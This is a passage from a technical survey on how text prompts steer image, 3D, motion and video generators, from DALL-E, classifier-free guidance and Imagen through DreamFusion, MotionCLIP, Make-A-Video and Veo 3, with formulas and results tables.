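Still, steering could follow unusual prompts well. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best version of the small GLIDE averaged 3.3. However, the team had chosen the prompts and told the raters to prioritize how well a picture matched its prompt over how good it looked. OpenAI had also denied them access to its full-size generators, so the test provides little evidence of how steering compared with the best trained systems.

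### DALL-E: continuing a caption with a picture

OpenAI's DALL-E generates images much as GPT-3 generates text, by predicting one token after another. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained the model to continue a caption with the tokens of an image.

This requires representing pictures as tokens. A 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, too many to predict one by one. The team first trained a network to compress each image into a 32 by 32 grid, with one of 8,192 possible tokens in each square, and to reconstruct the image from that grid. Fine details such as the texture of fur were often degraded, but the main objects usually remained recognisable.

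They then trained a transformer with 12 billion weights on 250 million captioned images. Each example was one sequence, with up to 256 caption tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens. Writing y for the caption and z₁ to z₁₀₂₄ for the image tokens, the probability of a picture given its caption is

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_{1024} \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{1024} p(z_i \mid y, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

DALL-E generates a picture by sampling image tokens one at a time, with the whole caption available at each step. The caption is the start of the same token sequence, so the model needs no separate text encoder.

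The team still used CLIP to pick the best of the 512 pictures it generated for each prompt, though most of the benefit came from the first 32. Picking among finished pictures is safer than following CLIP's gradient, because the generator would have produced every candidate anyway. A gradient search can change a picture until it scores well without matching the prompt.

Raters compared DALL-E with an earlier GAN on captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The majority thought DALL-E's image matched the caption better 93% of the time and looked more realistic 90% of the time, although the GAN had trained on COCO's captions and DALL-E had not. DALL-E did much worse than specialised models on a dataset of bird photographs. It also didn't reliably apply descriptions to the right objects. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters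 on both animals.

### Cross-attention: connecting words to parts of a picture

Reed's 2016 generator compressed each caption into 128 numbers and applied them to the whole picture. Cross-attention improves on this by connecting each part of the picture to each token of the prompt. For "a red bird on a blue fence", the area that becomes the bird can draw mainly on "red bird", and the area below it on "blue fence".

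In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) built a diffusion model that could be conditioned on text. To save computation, the model removes noise from a compressed version of the image instead of from its pixels. For text prompts, they shrank each side by a factor of eight, so a 256 by 256 image became a 32 by 32 grid. The diffusion model works entirely on this grid, including when it uses the prompt, and a decoder then turns the finished grid into a full-size picture.

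At several layers of the network, the model calculates

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The letters stand for three tables of numbers:

- Q holds the queries. There is one for each position in the picture, calculated from the model's current features at that position.
- K holds the keys. There is one for each token of the prompt, calculated from the text encoder's embedding of that token.
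- V holds the values. There is also one for each token, calculated from the same embedding with different weights. The values carry the information that the picture receives.

Multiplying Q by K, with K's rows and columns swapped, scores every position against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, just as it turns similarities into probabilities in CLIP's loss. Each position receives the weighted average of the values.

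Suppose the prompt is "a red bird" and, after the division, one position's scores for the three words are 0, 2 and 1. Softmax divides 1, e² and e by their sum, 11.11, to give weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so this position gets about two thirds of its text information from the value for "red". A position in the sky can have quite different weights. The model learns the parameters that produce Q, K and V during training, so nobody has to mark which word describes which region.

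The cross-attention formula also works with conditions other than sentences. Rombach and colleagues used it with labelled boxes that mark where objects should go. So cross-attention made text a practical condition but gave it no advantage over other inputs that a network can encode as a sequence.

In the same month, OpenAI's *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described a diffusion model that connects words and pictures in nearly the same way. The model already had self-attention layers, in which positions in the picture exchange information. The team added the caption's embeddings to these layers, so each position attends to the words and other positions together. Both systems used text encoders trained from scratch along with the generator. Stable Diffusion, the public model that grew out of latent diffusion in August 2022, used CLIP's pretrained text encoder instead.

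### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model's pictures may not follow the caption it is given closely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the caption's effect during generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method for class labels, and it also works for text. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion adopted it (*Generative Models*, 2026).

An earlier method by Dhariwal and Nichol used a separate classifier, whose gradient pushed the noisy image towards the wanted class at each step, much as CLIP's gradient pushes a picture towards a prompt. But this classifier had to be trained on noisy images, so developers couldn't use an ordinary one, and a classifier for every possible sentence would be hard to build. As with CLIP, following the classifier's gradient also risks fooling it.

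Ho and Salimans changed training only slightly. They replaced the condition with an empty one, written ∅, in a random portion of the examples, perhaps 10%, so the same network learned to predict noise both with and without the condition. Removing the condition from 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, but removing it from half gave worse pictures.

These two predictions can stand in for a classifier. Write ε(x, c) for the noise the model predicts in image x when the caption is c, and σ for the amount of noise present. For a well-trained model,

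$$\epsilon(x, c) \approx -\sigma \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) \qquad \epsilon(x, \varnothing) \approx -\sigma \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Because of the minus sign, removing the predicted noise makes the image more probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption c belongs to image x is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

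The left side is the gradient that a caption classifier would supply, and the right side needs only the two predictions. Suppose the aim is to favour images in proportion to p(x) · p(c | x)^s, so that the fit to the caption counts s times over. The model should then use the combined prediction

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\big]$$

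The guidance scale is s. At s = 0 the model uses its prediction without the caption, and at s = 1 it uses its prediction with the caption. Above 1, it moves past the prediction with the caption, further from the one without it. Ho and Salimans caution that the outputs of a real network are not exact gradients, so the formula may not match any actual classifier. The derivation explains where the formula comes from, but the case for using it is empirical.

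For an invented example, take one pixel on a scale from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Partway through generation its noisy value is 0.6, made up of 0.8 times the clean value plus 0.6 times the noise. Without the caption, the model predicts noise of 0.5. With the caption, it predicts 0.4. The estimate of the clean pixel is (0.6 − 0.6 × noise) / 0.8:

| Guidance scale s | Combined noise prediction | Estimated clean pixel |
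|---|---|---|
| 0 (no caption) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 (ordinary prediction) | 0.4 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.600 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1.125 |

The caption makes this pixel brighter, and guidance exaggerates the change. At a guidance scale of 10, the estimate exceeds 1, the maximum brightness of a pixel. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on Google's Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) traced the garish colours of strongly guided images to such values. The model receives its own out-of-range estimates at later steps, although its training data contained no such values. Cutting each value off at 1 prevented blank images but left colours too strong. A new method worked better. It sets a limit based on the image's most extreme pixel values and, if that limit is above 1, cuts values off there and divides the whole image by the limit. With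 a limit of 1.25, the pixel in the example becomes 0.9.

### Trading variety for fidelity

Guidance also makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike. Suppose half of a model's training pictures are close-ups for which the caption "a bird" has probability 0.9, and half are distant views for which it has probability 0.3. With s = 1, the ratio of close-ups to distant views among the generated pictures is 0.9 to 0.3, so a quarter are distant views. With s = 3, the ratio is 0.9³ to 0.3³, or 0.729 to 0.027, so fewer than 4% are. The generated pictures are more obviously birds, but distant views, which also fit the caption, have almost disappeared.

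Ho and Salimans measured the trade on ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. They used FID, which suffers when pictures lack variety, and the Inception score, which mainly rewards pictures that a classifier can label with confidence:

| Guidance scale s | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

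A little guidance made pictures easier to classify and the collection as a whole more like the real one. Further guidance continued to make pictures easier to classify, but made the collection less like the real one. Mild guidance also helped with text prompts, improving Rombach and colleagues' FID on COCO captions from 23.31 to 12.63 at a scale of 1.5.

People usually prefer pictures made with stronger guidance than the level that gives the best FID. GLIDE got its best FID at a scale of 1.5, but Nichol and colleagues chose 3 after asking raters to compare pictures. Rombach and colleagues used 10 for the example pictures in their paper. Stronger guidance makes the pictures generated from a prompt more alike, which someone who wants only one good picture may not notice.

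Ho and Salimans warned that losing variety could also do harm where some groups are already rare in the data. When Nichol and colleagues later prompted the small public version of GLIDE for "toys for girls", it produced more pink toys than it did for boys, and they observed that guidance amplified the model's biases. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because each step needs one prediction with the caption and one without.

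### Human raters compare two kinds of guidance

OpenAI used GLIDE to compare CLIP's gradient with classifier-free guidance on the same generator. Nichol and colleagues first trained a new CLIP on noisy images, because the public version had been trained on clean ones and might give poor gradients partway through generation. They then generated images for COCO captions with each method, using the guidance scale that raters had liked best for it.

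By CLIP's own score, CLIP guidance was better at matching captions. The team suspected that it was producing adversarial examples, so they showed raters pairs of pictures and asked which was more realistic or which fitted the caption better. They converted the answers into Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a larger gap means a more frequent win:

| Guidance | Realism | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|
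| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP's gradient | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Under the Elo formula, a gap of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a tie as half a win. Classifier-free guidance therefore has an expected win rate against CLIP guidance of about 71% on realism and 62% on caption fit. CLIP guidance helped pictures match their captions but made them hardly more realistic than no guidance. The human judgments support the team's suspicion, but they don't prove that adversarial patterns were the cause. They also show that a system's CLIP score is poor evidence once the system has used CLIP to improve that score.

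The small test by Crowson and colleagues favored CLIP guidance instead. With the public version of GLIDE, pictures made with CLIP guidance averaged 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for classifier-free guidance. That version had only 300 million weights in its main network, compared with 3.5 billion in the full model, and OpenAI had removed pictures of people from its training data. Many of the prompts also asked for particular artistic styles. CLIP had trained on much broader data and may have supplied knowledge that the small generator lacked, whereas classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has learned about a prompt.

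Raters also preferred the full GLIDE to DALL-E, judging its pictures more realistic 87% of the time and a better fit to the caption 69% of the time, even when CLIP was used to select DALL-E's best picture but not GLIDE's. GLIDE had less than a third as many weights and took about the same computation to train. It differed from DALL-E both in using cross-attention and in replacing token prediction with diffusion, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

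### DALL-E 2: from caption to image embedding to picture

DALL-E 2, from April 2022, put CLIP's joint embedding space in the middle of the generator. A network called the prior turns a caption y into a CLIP image embedding z, and a decoder then turns the embedding into a picture x:

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid z, y)\, p(z \mid y)$$

The prior is a diffusion model that removes noise from an embedding instead of an image. It produces two candidates, and the system keeps the one closer to the caption's text embedding. The decoder is a modified GLIDE that receives both the image embedding and the caption. It generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two further networks enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

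DALL-E 2's design kept more variety than GLIDE's. Ramesh and colleagues found that raters comparing the two chose DALL-E 2 about 49% of the time for realism, 45% for fit to the caption and 71% for variety. Stronger guidance made GLIDE's pictures for one prompt converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior determines much of the content before the decoder applies guidance, so the decoder can sharpen a picture with less effect on what it shows.

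The joint space also let users edit pictures with words. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, DALL-E 2 takes the difference between the text embeddings of the two descriptions, moves the photo's embedding in that direction and decodes the result. StyleCLIP had used text differences in a similar way, but DALL-E 2 was not limited to one kind of subject.

However, DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at giving the right colours to the right objects. Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it often mixed up the colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP image embedding does not clearly record which property belongs to which object. When they encoded real pictures with CLIP and decoded them again, colours moved between objects. The decoder also received the caption, which was meant to make up for such losses but helped little. The system also struggled to write words in pictures,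 perhaps because CLIP embeddings hold little information about spelling.

CLIP classified the picture of the apple with "iPod" on it as an iPod, but the decoder turned its embedding into pictures of apples and never into an iPod. So the embedding still held information about the apple that comparing it with class names had not revealed. Classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings had similarly recovered more information than comparison with class names could.

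### Imagen: a text encoder that had trained only on text

Every text encoder in these systems had been trained on captioned images, either as part of CLIP or along with the generator. In May 2022, Saharia and colleagues showed that Imagen could work without such an encoder. They used the encoder of T5, a language model that Raffel and colleagues had trained on web text, and kept its weights fixed. They trained only the generator, on about 860 million image-text pairs, to turn T5's embeddings into images.

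Because the text encoder's weights were fixed, the team could calculate the embeddings of all the captions once, before training the generator, so the encoder added almost nothing to the computation needed for training. It had 4.6 billion weights, more than twice as many as Imagen's main image network, which had 2 billion and produced pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Two smaller networks, which also had access to the text, enlarged these pictures.

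Saharia and colleagues then varied the size of each part. Larger T5 encoders steadily improved both the realism of the pictures and their fit to the prompt. Enlarging the image network also helped, but much less. They plotted FID against CLIP's score at many guidance scales so that the result did not depend on one choice of guidance, though both measures are imperfect.

The Imagen team also compared T5 with CLIP's text encoder by training Imagen with each. The two did about equally well on COCO captions, which mostly describe ordinary scenes, so a generator can do well on them without interpreting complex language well. The team then wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories that included colours, counting, positions, rare words and misspellings. In all 11 categories, raters preferred the pictures Imagen made with the largest T5 to those it made with CLIP, both for realism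 and for how well they matched the prompt.

The image generator therefore needed a good representation of language, but that representation could come from a model trained only on text. T5's embeddings distinguish a red cube on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red cube because the difference matters in text, and the generator can learn from captioned pictures what each arrangement looks like. This supports the idea that language became the usual control partly because developers could reuse pretrained text models. Captions were still important, since Imagen's generator needed hundreds of millions of them.

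T5's advantage over CLIP may owe as much to size as to training on text, since CLIP's basic text encoder had 63 million weights and T5's had 4.6 billion. Imagen's result shows that an encoder can do very well without image training, but not whether such training would help an encoder of T5's size.

By contrast, Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP's performance was less sensitive to the size of the text encoder than to the size of the image encoder, so they made the text encoder wider in larger models but never deeper. The findings probably differ because CLIP and Imagen use text for different tasks. CLIP can often match a caption to its picture by a few nouns, but a generator has to draw everything in the prompt, including details such as who is chasing whom, and it can't reliably get those right if the text encoder loses them.

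The way text was fed into the generator also mattered. Saharia and colleagues found that cross-attention to the full sequence of token embeddings clearly outperformed compressing the prompt into a single vector. This fits with DALL-E 2's trouble with the cubes, since that model relied on a single image embedding for most of the content.

Developers of the time reported progress mainly as FID on COCO captions:

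| System | How the prompt enters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (2021) | Caption tokens before image tokens | about 28 |
| Latent diffusion (2021) | Text encoder trained with the generator | 12.63 |
| GLIDE (2021) | Text encoder trained with the generator | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Predicted CLIP image embedding, plus the caption | 10.39 |
| Imagen (2022) | T5 encoder with fixed weights | 7.27 |

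These scores, from 2021 and 2022, can't isolate the effect of the text encoder, because the systems also differed in size, data and method. The figure for DALL-E comes from OpenAI's later papers, while Saharia and colleagues give 17.89. Their raters judged Imagen's pictures to fit COCO captions about as well as the real photographs did, with scores of 91.4 and 91.9 out of 100. But when asked which of the two looked more realistic, raters chose Imagen's picture only about 39% of the time.

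Google did not release Imagen, citing the risk of misuse and the stereotypes and offensive material in its training data. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, spread the use of CLIP's text encoder instead. Its developers later added a second text encoder and made the image network three times as large in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

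## Text control of 3D models, motion and video

By 2022 developers could train image generators on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but no comparable datasets existed for 3D objects, human movement or video. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) compares LAION-5B, which has 5 billion captioned images, with the largest public collection of 3D objects, which has about 10 million objects that are less varied and have poorer labels. Developers therefore used image models that had already learned to link words with pictures, and looked for ways to connect their own data to pictures. This is easy for 3D objects because ordinary graphics software can turn them into pictures from any angle.

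### 3D objects that CLIP scores highly

In *CLIP-Forge*, Sanghi, Chu and colleagues (2021) trained a 3D shape generator without any descriptions of the shapes. They first trained a network to compress each shape, given as a 32 by 32 by 32 grid of filled and empty cells, into 128 numbers and to reconstruct the shape from them. They then rendered pictures of each shape, embedded the pictures with CLIP, and trained a second network to generate the 128 numbers from a picture's embedding. To generate a shape from text, they replaced the picture's embedding with that of a prompt such as "a round chair".

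OpenAI had got poor pictures from the same swap when it fed text embeddings to DALL-E 2's decoder. The swap did less harm here, perhaps because the shapes were coarse and came from only 13 classes, so a rough match was enough to produce a chair or a car. A classifier recognised the intended class in 83% of the shapes generated from more than 200 prompts. Two models trained directly on descriptions of shapes managed 4% and 7%, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because the only descriptions available covered chairs and tables, while the prompts covered all 13 classes.

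Generated objects reflected finer distinctions in the prompt less reliably. Sanghi and colleagues showed raters one object generated from a plain class name and one from a more specific prompt, and asked which fitted the specific prompt. Most raters chose correctly for 71% of the pairs. Eight out of nine picked the right object for "a circular bench", but none did for "a laboratory bench".

In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) also used no collection of shapes. They represented an object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small network that takes the coordinates of a point in space and returns the colour and density at that point. The renderer follows a ray through each pixel and combines the colours along it, so that dense matter hides whatever is behind it. Their method renders the object from a random direction, measures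 CLIP's similarity between the picture and the prompt, and works backwards through CLIP and the renderer to adjust the NeRF's weights so that the similarity increases. This is in effect the VQGAN-CLIP search applied to a 3D object instead of a flat picture.

CLIP also gave high scores to 3D scenes that looked wrong. Without further constraints, the search filled the space with half-transparent floating matter. Jain and colleagues added a term that rewarded empty space until 88% of the light passed through the scene. They also put random noise and checkerboards behind the object and confined the object to a box. Varying the camera angle mattered too, because a narrow range of angles tended to produce flat objects.

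### DreamFusion and score distillation

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the NeRF but replaced CLIP with Imagen. Unlike CLIP, a diffusion model has learned what realistic pictures look like, and its noise prediction indicates how each pixel should change. The team called their method score distillation sampling. It starts from a NeRF with random weights and repeats these steps:

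1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render the object as a 64 by 64 picture x.
2. Choose a random noise level t and mix the picture with random noise ε, giving z = αx + σε. The level t sets α and σ.
3. Give z and the prompt c to Imagen, whose weights stay fixed, and take its guided noise prediction ε̂.
4. Subtract the noise that step 2 added. The difference shows which way the prompt pulls each pixel.
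5. Work backwards through the renderer and adjust the NeRF's weights so that the picture moves that way.

With θ for the NeRF's weights, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\hat{\epsilon}(z, c) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The 𝔼 is an average over noise levels and random noise, w(t) sets how much each noise level counts, and ∂x/∂θ is the rate at which each pixel changes with each of the NeRF's weights.

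As an invented example, if a rendered pixel has value 0.5, α is 0.8, σ is 0.6 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If Imagen predicts noise of 0.8, the implied clean value is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.275, which is darker than the rendering. The difference ε̂ − ε is 0.3, and because the update moves against the gradient, it darkens the pixel. If Imagen had predicted 0.5, this pixel would have had no effect on the object.

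The formula deliberately omits one factor from the full gradient of a diffusion model's training loss, the factor that describes how Imagen's prediction changes with its input. Calculating that factor means working backwards through Imagen, which takes a lot of computation, and the result is unreliable at low noise levels. Poole and colleagues found that the shortened gradient produced realistic pictures and the full one did not. They also proved that the shortened version is the gradient of a measure of how far noisy versions of the rendering are from what is probable under Imagen for the prompt.

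DreamFusion needed no 3D training data, but each object took 15,000 optimization steps, or about an hour and a half on a machine with four of Google's TPU chips. Some steps rendered the object without its colours, because otherwise the optimization could produce a flat surface with a picture that matched the prompt, such as a squirrel, instead of a 3D shape.

The team tested how well the objects matched 153 prompts by giving a CLIP model a rendering and checking whether it picked the right caption from a set. They also rebuilt Dream Fields with DreamFusion's 3D representation, so that the comparison was mainly between CLIP and Imagen as the source of the gradient:

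| Method | Right caption, in colour | Right caption, shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamFusion | 75.1% | 42.5% |

In colour, the rebuilt Dream Fields scored higher than the real photographs paired with the captions (77.1%), but it scored barely above chance when the colours were removed. CLIP's gradient mostly produced suitable textures, while Imagen's also produced recognisable shapes.

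### Faces on several sides

Score distillation often gave an animal a second face on the back or side of its head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. One cause, according to the survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), is probably that image collections contain too many pictures taken from the front. Another is that the image model has no input for the camera's position. DreamFusion therefore adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues, 2024) points out that such phrases only approximate a camera position, and that image models sometimes fail to follow them.

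*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) shows that existing forms of score distillation also optimize each view independently toward the most probable image. The most probable image of a dog shows its face, so the method can put an extra face on the back, which isn't penalized as long as no single rendering looks wrong.

Strong guidance probably adds to the problem, because it favours typical pictures. DreamFusion's setting corresponds to a guidance scale of 101, while Rombach and colleagues used 10 for their example images. Lower settings made DreamFusion's objects too smooth. At 101, the results were still often oversaturated, and different runs of the same prompt produced nearly the same object.

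Without view phrases in the prompt, DreamFusion produced a bulldog with several faces, although that version had the best CLIP score on renderings without lighting. Adding the phrases helped, but Fei and colleagues found that most of the leading methods they tested still failed more than half the time, even on prompts as simple as "a corgi".

Objects made with MVDream had fewer extra faces. This version of Stable Diffusion generates several views of an object together and takes exact camera positions as input. Its developers trained it partly on renderings of 3D objects, and the results lacked variety and realism. Refining the objects with the ordinary Stable Diffusion made them more realistic but brought back some of the extra faces. The models learned about viewpoints from the 3D data and about appearance from captioned photographs, and it was hard to get the full benefit of both.

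### From a prompt to a picture to an object

Newer 3D generators mostly train on 3D objects directly and need no search for each prompt. *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (2024) introduced Microsoft's TRELLIS, which learned from 500,000 objects and generates a new one in about 10 seconds. One network generates the coarse overall shape on a 64 by 64 by 64 grid. A second generates a list of numbers describing the local surface and appearance at each occupied cell, and a decoder turns these lists into a finished object. TRELLIS accepts either text or a picture. According to *SK-Adapter* (2026), TRELLIS encodes text with CLIP and pictures with DINOv2, the image network that learned without captions.

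Pictures have since become the main input. *Hunyuan3D 2.0* (2025) describes a system that generates an untextured shape from a picture and then paints it using several views, and *Hunyuan3D 2.5* (2025) keeps this order. TRELLIS.2, the successor to TRELLIS, encodes its input picture with DINOv3, according to *Tetris3D* (2026). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) notes that TRELLIS.2's improvements mainly concern picture input. Someone who has only a prompt can first have an image generator draw the object, and the 3D generator then receives only the picture.

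In *Omni123*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) judge that direct generation of 3D objects from text "still lags far behind", and they blame the large difference between text and 3D data. A picture is closer to 3D data because it shows details that a prompt usually leaves out, such as the curve of a chair's back or the thickness of its legs.

Two systems from 2026 try to connect text more directly to the 3D generator. *GAP3D* (Gkotsi, Zadaianchuk and Derakhshani, 2026) leaves an existing picture-to-3D generator unchanged and trains a diffusion model to turn a vision-language model's representation of the prompt into the image features that the generator takes as input. DALL-E 2's prior also predicted image features from text, but as a single embedding, whereas GAP3D produces one for each patch of an imagined picture. Training it required mainly ordinary captioned images. So far it conveys the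 general subject better than fine detail.

Ye and colleagues instead trained one transformer to predict text, image and 3D tokens in a shared sequence. The first training stage used 120 million pairs of images and 3D objects, 64 million pairs of text and images, and only 9 million pairs of text and 3D objects. A vision-language model captioned 5 million 3D objects from pictures taken from several sides. For each object, it described each view, inferred the object's orientation and wrote a detailed caption, then shorter ones that imitated human examples. The team then removed captions that fitted badly. Web images had the advantage of captions that people had already written, but by this point developers could generate captions for data that had none.

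### Movements named after people

Recordings of human movement are scarce and expensive, and their labels are brief. Tevet, Gordon and colleagues, in *MotionCLIP*, had about 40 hours of them, with labels such as "throwing the ball". They trained an encoder to turn two seconds of movement into an embedding z, and a decoder to turn the embedding back into movement. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.01\,\big[1 - \cos(\text{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(t), z)\big] + 0.01\,\big[1 - \cos(\text{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(s), z)\big]$$

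The first term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the movement. The second pulls z towards CLIP's embedding of the label t, and the third pulls it towards CLIP's embedding of s, a rendered image of one random frame. After training, the decoder can turn CLIP's embedding of any prompt into movement.

Given the prompt "couch", MotionCLIP produced a figure sitting down, and given "Williams sisters", it produced a tennis serve. "Usain Bolt" and "Swan lake" gave recognisable signature moves, and "Spiderman" gave a web-swinging gesture that was not in the training recordings. CLIP had probably learned from captioned photographs to associate the Williams sisters with tennis, and MotionCLIP had learned to place movements like a tennis serve in the same part of CLIP's embedding space. These were selected examples, and the method did not work consistently for famous names, failing to produce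 Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration or Superman's pose.

A small user study supports the claim that the knowledge came from CLIP. Thirty people compared MotionCLIP with a copy whose text encoder was trained from scratch on the movement labels. One set of prompts named actions from the training data, and the other named Olympic sports absent from those labels. Participants preferred MotionCLIP in 75% of comparisons on one set and 95% on the other.

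MotionCLIP still needed the movement labels. In a test of recognising 60 kinds of action, it was right 40.9% of the time. Leaving out the rendered pictures during training lowered this to 35.1%, but leaving out the labels lowered it to 4.5%. A single picture of a plain computer-generated figure probably gives CLIP too little information about the movement.

### Video from captioned pictures and uncaptioned clips

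In *Make-A-Video*, Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) used captioned images to teach a model what things look like and what people call them, and uncaptioned video clips to teach it how things move.

Make-A-Video started with an image generator trained on 2.3 billion images, using DALL-E 2's design of a prior followed by a decoder. To produce 16 frames instead of one picture, it added a layer that combines information across time after each layer that combines information across a picture. The new layers initially passed on their input unchanged, so before any video training the model produced 16 unrelated pictures that each fitted the prompt. Training on about 10 million clips then taught the decoder to turn these into a continuous scene. Further networks increased the number of frames to 76 and enlarged the frames. The prior was the only part that received text, and it never trained on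 video.

Make-A-Video could learn without captioned clips because captions of still pictures already name many actions, such as a woman drinking coffee. In a comparison on 300 prompts with CogVideo, a model trained on captioned clips, raters preferred Make-A-Video 77% of the time for quality and 71% for fit to the prompt. The result shows that a good video generator can be trained without captioned clips, but it doesn't show that such captions are useless, because the two models differed in many ways.

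Developers later used models to caption video clips as well. For its 2024 video model Sora, OpenAI trained a captioning model and used it to describe the training videos. Google's Veo 3, from 2025, generates speech and sound effects along with the picture, so a prompt can specify what a character says.

### Veo 3 as a general vision system

GPT-3 could take on a new language task from a description of it. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested whether Veo 3 could do the same with visual tasks. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a typed instruction, and examined the eight-second video that followed. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for all edges to turn into black outlines and for the objects to fade away. They tried 62 tasks, with 12 videos for each:

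| Task | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Removing blur from a picture | 100% |
| Opening a jar with two robot hands | 100% |
| Outlining edges | 92% |
| Packing the objects that fit into a backpack | 75% |
| Completing a 4 by 4 sudoku | 67% |
| Covering each object in its own flat colour | 33% |
| Moving a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Colourising a picture | 8% |

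The researchers judged these videos themselves. They also measured seven tasks more formally, usually with ten attempts at each picture. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 by 5 mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 on edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

Some of these scores overstate the model's ability because they count the best of ten attempts, and often the best frame of the video. A user could not identify the best attempt or frame without knowing the answer. In one task, Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals without losing or adding any. It succeeded within ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures, but ten random guesses of a number from one to nine would include the right one 69% of the time. On visual puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 was right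 less often than the one time in three expected from guessing. It tended to rotate or reflect the object along the wrong axis.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the success rate. The team tried ten prompts for completing a symmetrical pattern of coloured cells. On random patterns, the prompt that began "Instantly reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis" succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 4% for one that requested a "static, smooth, realistic animation completing the pattern". Veo 3 also tended to keep changing the scene after it had finished a task. Asking for a spinning colour wheel in a corner directed this movement away from the completed pattern.

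When the team asked Veo 3 to show each object in a flat colour, a green background worked better than a white one, which they attributed to the many green screens in video footage. This suggests that "zero-shot" needs qualifying, because although nobody deliberately trained Veo 3 for these tasks, web video probably contains plenty that resembles some of them.

It is also unclear how much the video model contributed to these results. The public service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the video model, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the sudoku solutions probably came from that language model. They found that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. This makes the video model the more likely source of those solutions, but the source remains uncertain for many of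 the 62 tasks.

### What captions of still pictures leave out

CLIP-Forge, DreamFusion, MotionCLIP and Make-A-Video could borrow from image models because their data can be turned into pictures, by rendering an object or taking a single frame. Anything a single picture can show carried over well, including how things look and the people and places that captions name, but relationships between pictures carried over poorly. For example, generated 3D objects can have extra faces because each view can look fine by itself.

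Movement has the same problem. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that Make-A-Video could not learn the difference between waving a hand from left to right and from right to left. The two clips can contain the same frames in opposite orders, and its training never connected words with frame order. MotionCLIP had trouble with left, right and counter-clockwise, even though some movement labels were available. CLIP had learned from still pictures, whose captions seldom mention such directions.

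Video captions can describe the order of events, but they rarely give exact timing, speeds or forces. Someone describing a clip of a falling glass might write that it breaks, but probably not how fast it fell or where the pieces went. Veo 3 still made physical mistakes in 2025. In one video, a falling glass landed upright and unbroken, and in another, a golf ball passed through the neck of a vase too narrow for it. The model also failed to move objects along arrows drawn on the first frame.

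More footage may correct the physical mistakes without better captions, since Make-A-Video learned movement from clips with no text. But more footage alone would not let a user choose when the glass falls or what path the ball takes. That control requires either training captions that state such details or an input other than words.

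## What image models use of a prompt

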